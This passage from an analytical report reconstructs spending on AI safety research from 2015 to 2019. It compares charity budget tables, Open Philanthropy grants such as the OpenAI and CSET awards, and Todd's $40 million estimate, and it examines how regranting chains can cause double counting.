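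Later headcounts don't supply the missing figures. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has a graph that goes back to 2010, but it applies each organisation's recent headcount to every year since its founding. It therefore shows DeepMind with 30 technical safety staff in 2010 and OpenAI with 15 in 2016. When a reader objected that the total for 2015 was too high, McAleese agreed and suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one person and added staff at a steady rate. That method would still give DeepMind about 13 people in 2016, when Farquhar counted three or four. But it would give OpenAI only four in 2018, fewer than the engineer believed were there.

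### Did higher spending mean more research?

Even a perfect record of company spending would be hard to compare with spending elsewhere, because several key researchers had moved to companies from non-profits and universities. Farquhar estimated that a move from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI would raise a researcher's cost in his model roughly tenfold, though not necessarily the value of their work. Some of the growth he measured therefore came from higher costs for the same researchers.

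Most of these moves would increase spending by less than tenfold, at least on Farquhar's own figures. MIRI spent $1.75 million in 2016 and had seven research fellows, or $250,000 per fellow including support staff and overheads. Moving one of them to DeepMind would replace that $250,000 with the $300,000 Farquhar assumed for a company researcher. The increase would be much larger for someone living on a small grant, such as Katja Grace, whose one-year grant for AI Impacts was $49,310, about a sixth of Farquhar's company figure. It would also be larger if he had used real salaries instead of the same $300,000 for everyone.

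The move could also make the researcher more productive. Farquhar added in a footnote that a researcher at DeepMind might conceivably be ten times more valuable than the same person elsewhere. He gave no reasons, but plausible ones include more computing power and the chance to influence the people building the most advanced systems. If he was right, the spending figures would understate the growth in useful work. But salaries are poor evidence for this. Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers of several times what OpenAI paid him, so the same person could have added very different amounts to the totals depending on which lab he chose.

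## What do the yearly charity comparisons add up to?

Spending by charities and university institutes is easier to total than spending by companies, because many charities and institutes will tell donors what they spend. Each December from 2016 to 2019, a pseudonymous reviewer with a background in finance published a long comparison of organisations working on AI safety. The reviewer read each organisation's papers from that year, compared them with its budget, and decided where to donate. The reviewer likened this to the work of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, or of an analyst choosing investments.

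None of the four comparisons gives a total for the field. A donor choosing between MIRI and CHAI needs to know what each one spends and how long its money will last, and the reviewer usually tried to report both. In both 2018 and 2019, the reviewer wrote that the field's funding was still growing, but didn't say by how much. Readers can work that out from the budgets, at least for the organisations that provided them.

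The reviewer relied mainly on public information, asked the organisations for anything missing, and sent most of them a draft to check. Some answers were more precise than others. In 2018 CHAI shared detailed accounts, while CSER gave what the reviewer called very rough numbers. The comparisons also came out before the end of the year, so the latest figures in each are estimates. Three of these estimates can be checked against MIRI's tax returns. Those for 2015 and 2016 are within 1% of the returns, but the $1.9 million for 2017 is about 10% too low. The reviewer had once interned at MIRI and had friends at many of the other organisations. These ties are a reason for caution about the rankings, but they hardly affect the budget figures.

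### The missing total

The table below lists every yearly budget or spending figure in the four comparisons, in millions of dollars. Where two comparisons cover the same year, the table uses the figure from the later one. A dash means that the reviewer gave no figure, not that the organisation spent nothing.

| Organisation | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.65 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 3.75 | 6.00 |
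| CHAI | – | – | – | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | – | – | – | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| CSER | – | – | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Ought | – | – | – | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Global Priorities Institute | – | – | – | – | 0.77 |
| AI Impacts | – | – | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| FHI | – | 1.41 | – | – | – |
| Sum | 1.75 | 3.33 | 3.04 | 7.78 | 12.48 |

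Three of these organisations have not appeared earlier in this report. Ought, a San Francisco non-profit, tested whether people could supervise AI on hard questions by splitting the questions into easier ones. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford studied the philosophy of how to do the most good. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a German and Swiss charity, ran the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how advanced AI might lead to very bad outcomes.

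FHI, CSER and the Global Priorities Institute reported in pounds. The table converts all their figures at $1.28 to the pound, roughly the average for 2019, so that currency movements don't look like growth. It lists each university year under the calendar year in which it ended.

The budgets for 2019 therefore add up to about $12.5 million, of which MIRI accounts for almost half. A five-cent change in the exchange rate would move the sum by only $0.07 million. CSER and the Global Priorities Institute, which budget by university year, both planned to spend more in 2019–20 than they had in 2018–19. Counting seven months of 2018–19 and five of 2019–20 would raise the 2019 sum to about $13.1 million.

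MIRI's figure is slightly too high. In a reply to the 2019 comparison, MIRI's chief operating officer expected spending of between $5.5 million and $6 million. That would put the sum between $12.0 million and $12.5 million.

### Who is missing?

FHI is the largest gap among the research institutes. It spent £1.1 million in 2016 but couldn't supply a figure for 2015 because a member of staff was away. In 2017 it asked the reviewer to leave it out. In 2018 and 2019 it didn't answer emails about donations, so the reviewer had no budget to report. However, the 2018 comparison mentions a grant to FHI of $13.4 million over three years, mostly for AI safety, and names FHI as the only organisation whose budget might exceed MIRI's. Spent evenly, the grant would add about $4.5 million a year, but the reviewer thought FHI was short of suitable people rather than money, so it may have spent the grant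 more slowly.

The comparisons include no safety budgets for DeepMind, OpenAI or Google Brain. The reviewer discussed their papers but thought small donors couldn't do much to help companies with so much money. The reviewer also left out the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assuming it needed no more money after its $55 million launch grant. Spread evenly over five years, that grant would come to $11 million a year, nearly as much as the whole 2019 sum. But CSET had only just opened, and the reviewer described its work as mainly about near-term AI, which a strict purpose test might exclude.

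Several smaller groups are also missing:

- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had a £10 million award, but the comparisons don't say what it spent each year.
- FLI appears in all four comparisons, mostly as a source of grants, without a budget of its own.
- The 2016 comparison mentions CFAR, but the reviewer didn't know how to evaluate it.
- A group working on AI policy at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles, started with a $1.5 million grant in 2017. No yearly figure followed.
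- Volunteers ran the AI Safety Camp, which brought newcomers together to do research, and they didn't reply to a question about money.

To avoid double counting, the table also leaves out the grantmakers that the later comparisons describe.

These gaps are systematic because the reviewer was writing for donors, and organisations that didn't want donations had little reason to answer. In 2017, for example, CHAI wasn't looking for money, and the reviewer surveyed its papers only briefly and gave no budget. A year later it had room for more funding and shared its accounts. The sum of these budgets therefore tends to miss the organisations with the most money, which helps explain why it is less than a third of the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimated for 2019.

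The comparisons also leave out university researchers outside the named institutes. Farquhar's line items for 2016 add up to $6.54 million, about $3.2 million more than the comparisons. His line items for FLI's grantees and the three company teams total $3.39 million, enough to explain the difference. The two sources give quite similar figures for the institutes they both cover.

### Growth or wider coverage?

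The yearly sums do not reliably show how AI safety spending changed, because the list of organisations was different every year. The sums rose more than sevenfold between 2015 and 2019, but some of that change came from which organisations were listed. The sum fell in 2017 because FHI's $1.41 million was no longer included, while CSER and AI Impacts added only about $1 million.

A fairer measure follows only the organisations with figures for both years of each pair. The amounts are again in millions of dollars.

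| Years | Organisations with both figures | First year | Second year | Growth | Growth of the full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2016 | MIRI, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 1.75 | 1.92 | 10% | 90% |
| 2016 to 2017 | MIRI, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 1.92 | 2.02 | 5% | −9% |
| 2017 to 2018 | The same two, CSER and AI Impacts | 3.04 | 4.99 | 64% | 156% |
| 2018 to 2019 | The same four, CHAI, Ought and the Effective Altruism Foundation | 7.78 | 11.72 | 51% | 61% |

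Multiplying the last three growth rates gives an increase of 2.6 times between 2016 and 2019, compared with 3.75 times for the full sums. The first two rows are based on only two organisations, and the low estimate for MIRI in 2017 makes growth look too slow in 2017 and too fast in 2018. Using MIRI's tax returns instead of the reviewer's figures for 2016 and 2017 gives growth of 16% in 2017 and 53% in 2018, which is still an acceleration but a less abrupt one.

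This method has the opposite fault to the full sum, because it leaves out new organisations, which are a real part of a field's growth. Of the $4.74 million rise in 2018, $1.95 million came from the four organisations with figures for both years. Another $0.50 million came from Ought, which the reviewer dates to 2018, and is probably all new activity. The remaining $2.29 million came from CHAI and the Effective Altruism Foundation, which were both already at work in 2017 but had no figure in that year's comparison. Wider coverage could therefore account for nearly half of the apparent growth in 2018. The true share is lower, since CHAI was a young centre and must have been growing, but the comparisons don't contain the 2017 figure needed to calculate it.

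The distortion is much smaller in 2019. The Global Priorities Institute was the only organization added to the table that year, and the reviewer says it was founded in 2018, so most of its $0.77 million was probably growth.

MIRI accounts for most of the remaining increase. It contributed $1.85 million of the $1.95 million increase among the four organisations in 2018, and $2.25 million of the $3.94 million increase among the seven in 2019. Without MIRI, the two groups grew by 9% in 2018 and 42% in 2019. MIRI's chief operating officer attributed its higher spending after 2017 mostly to a doubling of its staff, with more of the new people arriving in 2019 than in 2018.

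The officer was answering a reader who had divided $6 million by 18 staff and thought the result, $333,000 each, was high. MIRI had 30 people, so the figure was $200,000 each. Some had worked there for only part of the year, so a full year of work would have cost more per person. Even so, growth at MIRI seems to have come from adding people rather than spending much more on each, unlike the moves to company labs that worried Farquhar.

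### Budgets that cover more than AI

Farquhar tried to count only the AI share of each organisation's budget. The comparisons usually give the whole budget, so a simple sum includes work on asteroids, nuclear war and moral philosophy.

In 2017 the reviewer estimated that a bit less than half of CSER's money went to AI risk. Copies of that comparison disagree about the currency of CSER's budget: one gives $750,000, and a later, corrected copy gives £750,000. The figure in pounds is almost certainly right, since CSER later reported spending £789,000 in 2017–18. If the share was 45%, CSER spent about $0.43 million on AI risk in 2017, and counting only that amount lowers the sum for the year from $3.04 million to $2.51 million.

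The AI share may have been lower by 2019. The comparison for that year describes 11 publications led by CSER's researchers, only three of which are about AI. The others deal with subjects such as climate diplomacy, animal feed and debt after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. The number of papers is a crude guide to spending, because some papers take much longer than others. But if spending had been proportional to it, CSER would have spent about $0.28 million on AI in 2019, compared with $0.46 million at the earlier share.

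The Global Priorities Institute is harder to classify. In 2018 the reviewer wrote that its research was not directly AI safety work, and a year later that much of it was relevant to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the institute's papers on decision theory and moral uncertainty might help someone design a safe AI, but its purpose was to work out priorities for doing good in general. Under Farquhar's purpose test, most of its budget would probably not count as AI safety spending.

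The Effective Altruism Foundation used to work on several causes, but in 2018 it told the reviewer that it now focused almost entirely on AI, so its whole budget may belong in the total. However, in 2019 its researchers led no papers that the reviewer considered directly relevant to AI alignment, down from four in 2018. The foundation may have had a slow year, collaborated on papers led by others, or defined AI work more broadly than the reviewer did.

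Counting only MIRI, CHAI, Ought and AI Impacts, which worked on AI alone, gives $9.3 million for 2019, including some near-term research at CHAI. Adding the Effective Altruism Foundation's full budget, 45% of CSER's and half of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's brings the total to $11.0 million. The half is an assumption, because the comparisons give no share for that institute. Mixed budgets therefore inflate the 2019 sum by between $1.5 million and $3.2 million, which is less than FHI alone might add.

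### Plans and outcomes

Some estimates of the field's size use budgets for the year ahead because actual spending isn't available yet. The comparisons allow a test of this method for 2019. Eight organisations gave a 2019 budget in December 2018 and another figure for 2019 a year later, shown here in millions of dollars.

| Organisation | Budget given in 2018 | Spending given in 2019 | Difference |
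|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 4.80 | 6.00 | +25% |
| CHAI | 3.00 | 2.00 | −33% |
| Global Priorities Institute | 1.50 | 0.77 | −49% |
| CSER | 1.00 | 1.03 | +3% |
| Ought | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | 0.93 | 1.13 | +22% |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 0.50 | 0.25 | −50% |
| AI Impacts | 0.36 | 0.32 | −12% |
| Sum | 13.09 | 12.48 | −5% |

Total planned spending was within 5% of actual spending, but mostly by luck. MIRI spent $1.2 million more than it had planned, and the other seven organizations together spent $1.8 million less, a shortfall of 22%.

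MIRI also outspent an earlier plan. According to the 2017 comparison, it aimed to spend $3.5 million in 2019, to pay for new researchers and an engineering team, but it spent more than that a year early, $3.75 million in 2018. The 2017 plan would have been $2.5 million too low as an estimate of MIRI's 2019 spending.

The shortfalls have different causes. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's $0.5 million was a target that depended on raising money, as it wanted $1.5 million over three years so that its main staff could work full-time. It had about $280,000 when the reviewer wrote in 2018. The Global Priorities Institute's gap arises partly because its spending figure covers the university year that ended in 2019, and it planned to spend £1.4 million in the next one. CHAI spent a third less than it had planned despite having about two years of expenses in reserve, so a lack of money can't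 have been the reason. Hiring may have taken longer than it expected, a risk that Farquhar's forecast also included for new university programmes.

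## What do grant records show for 2017 to 2019?

Totals based on grants are much higher than totals based on budgets. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used grant records to estimate that AI safety received $40 million a year around 2019. The budgets in the yearly charity comparisons add up to about $12.5 million. Almost all of the difference comes from two awards, one to OpenAI and one to CSET.

### How Todd got to $40 million

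Todd made his estimate in early 2020 and adjusted it slightly before publishing it in 2021. He estimated that effective altruists gave $416 million a year to all causes, and AI was one of ten lines in his table.

Most of the AI figure comes from Open Philanthropy's public database. Todd averaged its grants for 2017 to 2019 because the foundation often commits money for three years or more and a single year's total can be very high or very low. He then added other donors, who he guessed gave a combined $30 million a year to long-term causes and to effective altruism itself. To get this number, he added up donations from the medium-sized donors he knew of, rounded up a bit, and divided the result among causes based on his impressions. He called this part especially uncertain and didn't say how much of the $30 million he assigned to AI.

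The $40 million is therefore how much one movement was committing per year, not an estimate of what anyone spent in 2019. People often quote it as 2019 spending, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset on the field's history, describes it that way.

Todd left out donors who don't describe their giving as effective altruism. He would have excluded, for example, the Hewlett Foundation's November 2019 grant to CSET of $2 million over two years for work on AI and cybersecurity (*Georgetown University*). He also left out the cost of running Open Philanthropy. Because he was counting donations, his estimate also omits the salaries that DeepMind and Google Brain paid their own safety researchers.

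Todd's article also gives a larger figure for AI, $83 million, but this is not a spending total. It includes $43 million for the labour of about 430 committed effective altruists, valued at an assumed $100,000 each. Todd used the figure to compare causes and warned that the assumed value could be off by a factor of ten.

### The OpenAI and CSET awards

Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, at $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid the grant, lists the same amount and terms in its record, *OpenAI — General Support*. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI didn't have to spend it on safety. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement in response.

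Open Philanthropy treated the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, while noting that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI in general. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from this partnership than from the research it funded. By that reasoning, the whole $30 million counts as spending on reducing AI risk, even if OpenAI spent nearly all of it on other things. The grant's $10 million a year was more than a third of OpenAI's expenses in 2017 and about a fifth in 2018.

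CSET received a grant of $55 million over five years in January 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The think tank advises the American government on security and new technology, and its first focus was AI. Open Philanthropy again labels the grant "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

Whether CSET belongs in a narrow total depends on whether we go by Open Philanthropy's purpose or CSET's own. Open Philanthropy argued that national security officials too often confuse technological superiority with safety, and that better advice could reduce the risk of accidents and arms races. CSET's goals were broader. It aimed to follow technology in countries that matter to American policy, write briefings, and train people for policy jobs. Most of its budget would probably fail Farquhar's purpose test, though he wouldn't have excluded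 CSET merely for doing policy work.

One third of the two awards is $28.3 million. If Todd counted both in full, they make up 71% of his $40 million.

### What did Open Philanthropy award each year?

Todd didn't publish his yearly figures, but several sources together give most of them.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's AI awards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 million | Annual total in the 2026 dataset |
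| 2016 | $6.56 million | Annual total in the 2026 dataset |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | Annual total in the 2026 dataset |
| 2018 | At least $4 million | Subtraction from the total by early 2019 |
| 2019 | At least $58.4 million | Three known awards |

The 2015 figure matches the $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy added to FLI's first round of grants. Most of the 2016 figure is the grant that launched CHAI. The 2016 figure equals Farquhar's estimate of the whole field's spending that year only by coincidence, since CHAI had barely begun to use its money.

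The 2018 estimate of about $4 million comes from subtracting the CSET grant and the totals for 2015 to 2017 from Inside Philanthropy's figure of over $110 million by early 2019. The 2019 figure consists of the CSET grant, $2.325 million for that year's class of doctoral students in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, and the $1.11 million listed in Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Including smaller awards would raise the 2019 figure.

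These figures give an average of at least $35.2 million a year for 2017 to 2019. That leaves at most $4.8 million for other donors, or 16% of Todd's $30 million guess. This share seems low, but leaving out either CSET or OpenAI is less plausible. Without CSET, Open Philanthropy's average falls to about $17 million, and other donors would have to supply $23 million. That is hard to believe, because the $30 million also had to cover pandemics, other catastrophic risks and the movement's own organisations. Without OpenAI, other donors would have to supply about $15 million, which is possible. However, Todd cited the OpenAI grant as a reason Open Philanthropy's giving was unusually high in 2017, so his data evidently included it.

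The average depends heavily on which years are included. Todd's three-year period includes both awards, OpenAI's from early 2017 and CSET's from January 2019. Averaging 2016 to 2018 instead gives about $18 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly half as much.

The yearly totals are not much steadier over a longer period. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 awards, fits a straight line to the totals for 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.3 million a year in 2020 dollars but explains only 42% of the variation. A trend at least that steep would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The regression results imply that the yearly totals have a standard deviation of around $31 million, almost as large as the average Todd was trying to measure.

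The foundation's categories also add some uncertainty. Only three grants in the downloadable database had the AI label when that analysis was done, so its 107 grants came from the website's labels. Those labels don't exactly match the work funded either. The $1,995,425 in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) has the AI label, although FHI also studied other risks. In Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute*, the general grants of $100,000 to $250,000 a year for 2017 to 2019 are labeled "Global Catastrophic Risks", so a search for AI grants would miss them.

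A bigger uncertainty is how the database categorizes FHI's award of $13.4 million over three years, which the 2018 charity comparison described as mostly for AI safety. If Open Philanthropy made that award and labeled it as AI, its AI total by early 2019 would have been nearly $120 million. The total was described only as "over $110 million", so most of the award may be in another category. Todd made what he called minor adjustments to the database's categories, and he may have moved some of the award back to AI.

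When it announced the CSET grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that its annual giving on AI was still smaller than its giving on scientific research. Todd's table shows the opposite, with $40 million for AI and $22 million for scientific research. The discrepancy is unexplained. Todd may have counted some science grants under the diseases they were meant to fight, or Open Philanthropy may have been spreading its large AI awards over several years.

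### McAleese's reconstruction

Stephen McAleese, who also estimated company spending, used grant databases to build a yearly series of AI safety funding in 2023 and updated it in January 2025. He counted work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk, but not near-term concerns such as privacy, fairness and jobs. His chart stacks the main funders' grants for each year from 2014 to 2024, leaving out Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice. It mostly omits smaller funds, academic grants, individual donors and companies' own spending, so he thought his totals were probably too low.

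Up to 2019, the chart shows almost only Open Philanthropy's grants. The Long-Term Future Fund gave less than $3 million in total to AI safety before 2022, by McAleese's figures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants in 2019 were small. *SFF grants*, a copy of the fund's list, includes $130,000 to FLI, $70,000 to AI Impacts and $60,000 to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

The amounts McAleese called spending are awards, dated by when the funder made them. The typical grant is quite small. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but a few very large awards raised the mean to $1.67 million. Those large awards also determine which years look high.

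His totals also give a rough check on the years after 2017. He put Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving at $336 million by the end of 2023, including $73 million in 2022 and $46 million in 2023. Subtracting those two years, and the 2026 dataset's figures for 2015 to 2017 and for 2021, leaves about $84 million for 2018 to 2020. CSET would account for $55 million of that. The $84 million averages $28 million a year, between the $18 million for 2016 to 2018 and the $35 million for Todd's period.

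### Have later datasets changed the picture?

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* is the most recent attempt to collect the field's grants, but it offers no new estimate to replace Todd's. It lists his $40 million among several figures that shouldn't be added together, because estimates for the whole field already include the budgets of individual organisations.

The dataset has about $128 million in individual grants for 2014 to 2019, two thirds of it in grants to OpenAI and CSET. The dataset is far from complete. It lists only 79 grants from all funders up to 2026, while Open Philanthropy alone had made 107 by the time of the earlier analysis. A list like this will include the biggest grants but miss many small ones, so the $128 million is more useful as a rough check than as a total.

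The dataset's annual totals for Open Philanthropy add up to $304.5 million through 2024, including about $28 million in 2024. That leaves roughly $276 million through 2023, about $60 million less than McAleese's figure. The gap is close to the size of the CSET award, which the dataset lists among its individual grants but may have left out of the annual totals. This is worth checking before using the annual totals for 2019, because omitting that award could remove most of the year's total.

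In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord more cautiously put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. The book came out early that year, so his estimate was partly a forecast. The range fairly reflects how little was known, but it is too wide to help choose between the $12.5 million of budgets and Todd's $40 million, since it would contain both even if each had grown by a fifth in the meantime.

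### From $12.5 million to $40 million

The table below, in millions of dollars, starts from the budgets in the charity comparisons and adds what Todd counted and they didn't.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recipients' budgets for 2019 | 12.5 |
| One year of the OpenAI award | +10.0 |
| One year of the CSET award | +11.0 |
| Effect of averaging CSET's five-year award over three years | +7.3 |
| All other differences, net | −0.8 |
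| Todd's estimate | 40.0 |

The $7.3 million comes entirely from the averaging method. A three-year average suits a three-year grant, because one third of the award is also one year's share. OpenAI's award was for three years, as was the $3.75 million in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. CSET's money was meant to last five years, so averaging it over three gives $18.3 million a year instead of $11 million. Averaging by award date can also count money before it is spent. The Berkeley grant, for students working with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, dates from December 2019. It adds $0.37 million to the average, but the group could have spent almost none of it that year.

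Even $11 million is probably too high an estimate of CSET's spending in its first year, because new centres take time to hire. Even CHAI, which was three years old by then, spent well below its plan in 2019. If CSET did spend $11 million, it would have had $44 million left at the end of 2019, more than half the combined value of the two big awards.

CSET's spending must have increased later, because it received another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET expected its funding, by then over $100 million in total, to last through 2025. That averages more than $14 million a year over seven years, so an even $11 million a year is probably too high at first and too low later.

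The net difference of $0.8 million in the table is what remains after larger amounts partly offset each other. Todd's average includes money for people and groups missing from the list of budgets. FHI's 2017 award adds about $0.67 million a year and the 2019 fellowship class about $0.78 million. With the Berkeley grant, the total is $1.8 million, not counting other university grants.

In the other direction, the budgets include up to $3.2 million for work on subjects other than AI. They also include spending from earlier donations. MIRI took in $3.7 million more than it spent in 2017. By 2019 it was spending $6 million a year, of which the 2017 award from Open Philanthropy covered $1.25 million. Some of the rest came from donors whose giving Todd could include only by guessing.

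Todd's figure can also be adjusted to give a rough estimate of spending in 2019. Spreading the CSET and Berkeley awards evenly over their terms lowers it from $40 million to $32.3 million. Thin evidence for 2018 suggests that OpenAI's safety team accounted for 3% to 14% of its expenses. If so, only $0.3 million to $1.4 million of OpenAI's yearly $10 million paid for safety research, and the total falls to about $23 million. Leaving out CSET as well lowers it to between $11.6 million and $12.7 million.

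That is very close to the $12.5 million in budgets, but the two figures cover different sets of organisations. The budgets leave out FHI, and it isn't clear how much of FHI's $13.4 million award Todd counted as AI.

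## Where could the same dollar be counted twice?

Lists of budgets and lists of grants each miss something, but adding them together counts a dollar twice when a funder grants it and the recipient spends it. Regranting adds another entry for every organisation that passes the money on.

In 2019, for example, some of Jaan Tallinn's money reached Cambridge in four steps:

1. Tallinn donated to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research groups.
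2. BERI granted about $2 million to the new Survival and Flourishing Fund.
3. The fund granted $40,000 to CSER, the existential risk centre at Cambridge.
4. CSER had $40,000 more in its budget.

Counting the money at all four layers gives $160,000, but CSER could spend only $40,000. If 45% of CSER's work was on AI, only $18,000 of that belongs in an AI safety total.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes BERI's grant as its initial funding and names Tallinn as the source of BERI's money. BERI used to make grants from Tallinn's donations itself. According to *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, it then decided to hand this work to other groups, and the new fund took on some of it. This put another organization between Tallinn and the final recipients without adding any money. The fund's listed grants for 2019 total $1.8 million, so BERI's $2 million could have paid for all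 of them.

The four entries may also fall in different years. Tallinn gave BERI about $5 million in December 2017, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. If CSER's $40,000 came from that gift, it would appear under 2017 in a list of Tallinn's donations, under 2019 in BERI's and the fund's grants, and perhaps under 2020 in CSER's spending. Checking for duplicates one year at a time would miss some of them.

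### How long do the chains get?

Issa Rice's *Funding chains in the x-risk/AI safety ecosystem* maps which organisations have given money to which others. The 2019 edition of the yearly charity comparisons cited the map and joked that the community had so far managed chains only six links long. A commenter on Rice's post traced one of the longest, from an individual donor to EA Funds (the donation platform that includes the Long-Term Future Fund), then to BERI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FLI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the AI Safety Camp. A dollar that passed along the whole chain would appear seven times. Because the Centre for Effective Altruism set up EA Funds, it could even record that dollar twice in its own accounts.

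Probably no dollar passed through every link in the chain. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) describes EA Funds' link to BERI, a $14,838 grant that helped BERI get started. BERI didn't fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund until two years later, and it used Tallinn's money to do so. Even if BERI had saved the whole $14,838 and it had passed through every later link, the six extra entries would add only about $89,000.

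Rice's arrows have no amounts, and they include donations to any cause. A long chain therefore shows that double counting is possible, but not how large it is. The reviewer made a similar point and added that most of these organisations pass on only a fairly small part of their money.

### Does Farquhar's sheet repeat any money?

Farquhar counted spending by recipient, which kept most of these chains out of his totals. He wrote in his CEA article that he had tried to avoid double counting but might not have succeeded, because the field had so much regranting.

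Farquhar's example was the Strategic AI Research Centre. Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for it through FLI, and he listed it as an FHI project. His sheet has separate lines for the centre and the rest of FHI, and it lists none of the centre's money under FLI. If he had entered the $2.18 million that FLI paid out for research in 2016 as FLI spending, that year's total would have been a third higher.

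He was less careful with some smaller grants. Four amounts in the 2016 column may repeat money already in a host organisation's budget.

| Line in the sheet | Amount at risk | Host |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's FLI grant | $0.09 million | MIRI |
| AI Impacts | $0.02 million | MIRI |
| Oxford project on inferring human values | $0.08 million | FHI |
| Berkeley project on value alignment | At most $0.05 million | CHAI |
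| Worst case | $0.24 million | |

The two MIRI lines are almost certainly double counted. AI Impacts was a MIRI project, and MIRI handled its money, so MIRI's tax return should include both grants. The sheet's 2016 total for MIRI, including these grants, is $1.86 million, about $0.1 million more than the expenses in the return.

The same check does not reveal the double counting in 2017. The three lines add up to $2.10 million, just under the $2.12 million that MIRI spent, because Farquhar's main forecast was too low that year and the grants counted twice happen to make up most of the gap.

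The Oxford project is harder to judge. Its leader, Owain Evans, worked at FHI, and it isn't clear whether the FHI budget figure, which Farquhar got from a conversation, included Evans's grant. The grant and the lines for FHI and the strategy centre add up to $1.28 million. That is slightly more than Open Philanthropy's figure for FHI's expenses, about $1.23 million, which suggests a small double count. But it is less than the $1.41 million in the charity comparisons, so by that figure the grant could have been counted only once.

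Stuart Russell led both CHAI and the value alignment project at Berkeley, so the sheet may count some of the same money under both. For 2016, it lists $0.13 million for the project and $0.05 million for CHAI, which had only just opened. At most $0.05 million could therefore be counted twice, but without separate accounts for CHAI there is no way to tell whether any was.

At most $0.24 million was therefore counted twice, or 3.7% of Farquhar's $6.56 million total for 2016. None of the four lines that might overlap has any money in 2015, so removing this amount would lower the field's growth in 2016 from 100% to 93%. In the 2017 forecast, CHAI's budget is large enough to contain all of Russell's grant, and at most $0.28 million could be counted twice, or about 3% of the sheet's total for that year.

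The yearly charity comparisons may also count some money twice. Their 2019 budgets include $6.00 million for MIRI and $0.32 million for AI Impacts, whose finances MIRI still administered. If MIRI's figure already includes AI Impacts, the $12.48 million total is 2.6% too high.

### Why are lists of funders riskier?

Most research groups spend their money on their own work, so adding up their budgets counts little of it twice. But funders often give to other funders, so adding up their grants can count a large part of a fund's income twice, once when the fund receives it and again when the fund grants it out.

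The Long-Term Future Fund is the clearest case. About half of its money came from Open Philanthropy, according to McAleese, whose yearly series includes grants from both funders. To avoid double counting, he removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund and kept the fund's own grants.

By using the fund's own grants, McAleese could count only the money that went to AI safety, in the year the fund awarded it. About 53% of the fund's grants had gone to AI safety when he wrote, and the rest had gone to subjects such as pandemics. Keeping Open Philanthropy's grants and removing half of the fund's would have been less accurate.

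McAleese's correction makes little difference before 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund gave less than $3 million to AI safety before 2022, so if half of that came from Open Philanthropy, less than $1.5 million would be double-counted over about five years. The correction matters more later, because Open Philanthropy gave the fund $3.1 million in 2023 alone. McAleese also names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a significant donor to the Long-Term Future Fund, but he doesn't mention removing its grants. Some double counting may therefore remain in his later years, though it shouldn't affect 2019, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed no grant to the Long-Term Future Fund.

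A list of recommended grants can cause double counting even without regranting. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists a recommended grant of $150,000 to CFAR, the rationality training charity, but a private donor ended up paying it instead of the fund. Adding the fund's recommendations to that donor's gifts would count the $150,000 twice.

Estimators can also undercount by removing grants that only look like duplicates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) covers a round in which the fund and Tallinn used the same advisers but made separate grants. Nine organisations appear twice. Ought, for example, was to get $100,000 from the fund and $150,000 from Tallinn, so deleting either entry as a duplicate would make the total too low. Tallinn's grants in that round came to $1.09 million, more than the fund's $920,000, but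 the fund's list of past grants omits them.

### What happens if the grantmakers are added to the 2019 budgets?

The 2019 charity comparison covers several grantmakers as well as the research groups they support. The table below shows how much three of the grantmakers gave, in thousands of dollars, and how much of that went to organisations whose budgets are already counted in the $12.48 million.

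| Grantmaker | Grants in 2019 | Known grants to organisations in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| BERI | 1,616 | 600 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 1,800 | 350 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1,757 | 100 |
| Sum | 5,173 | 1,050 |

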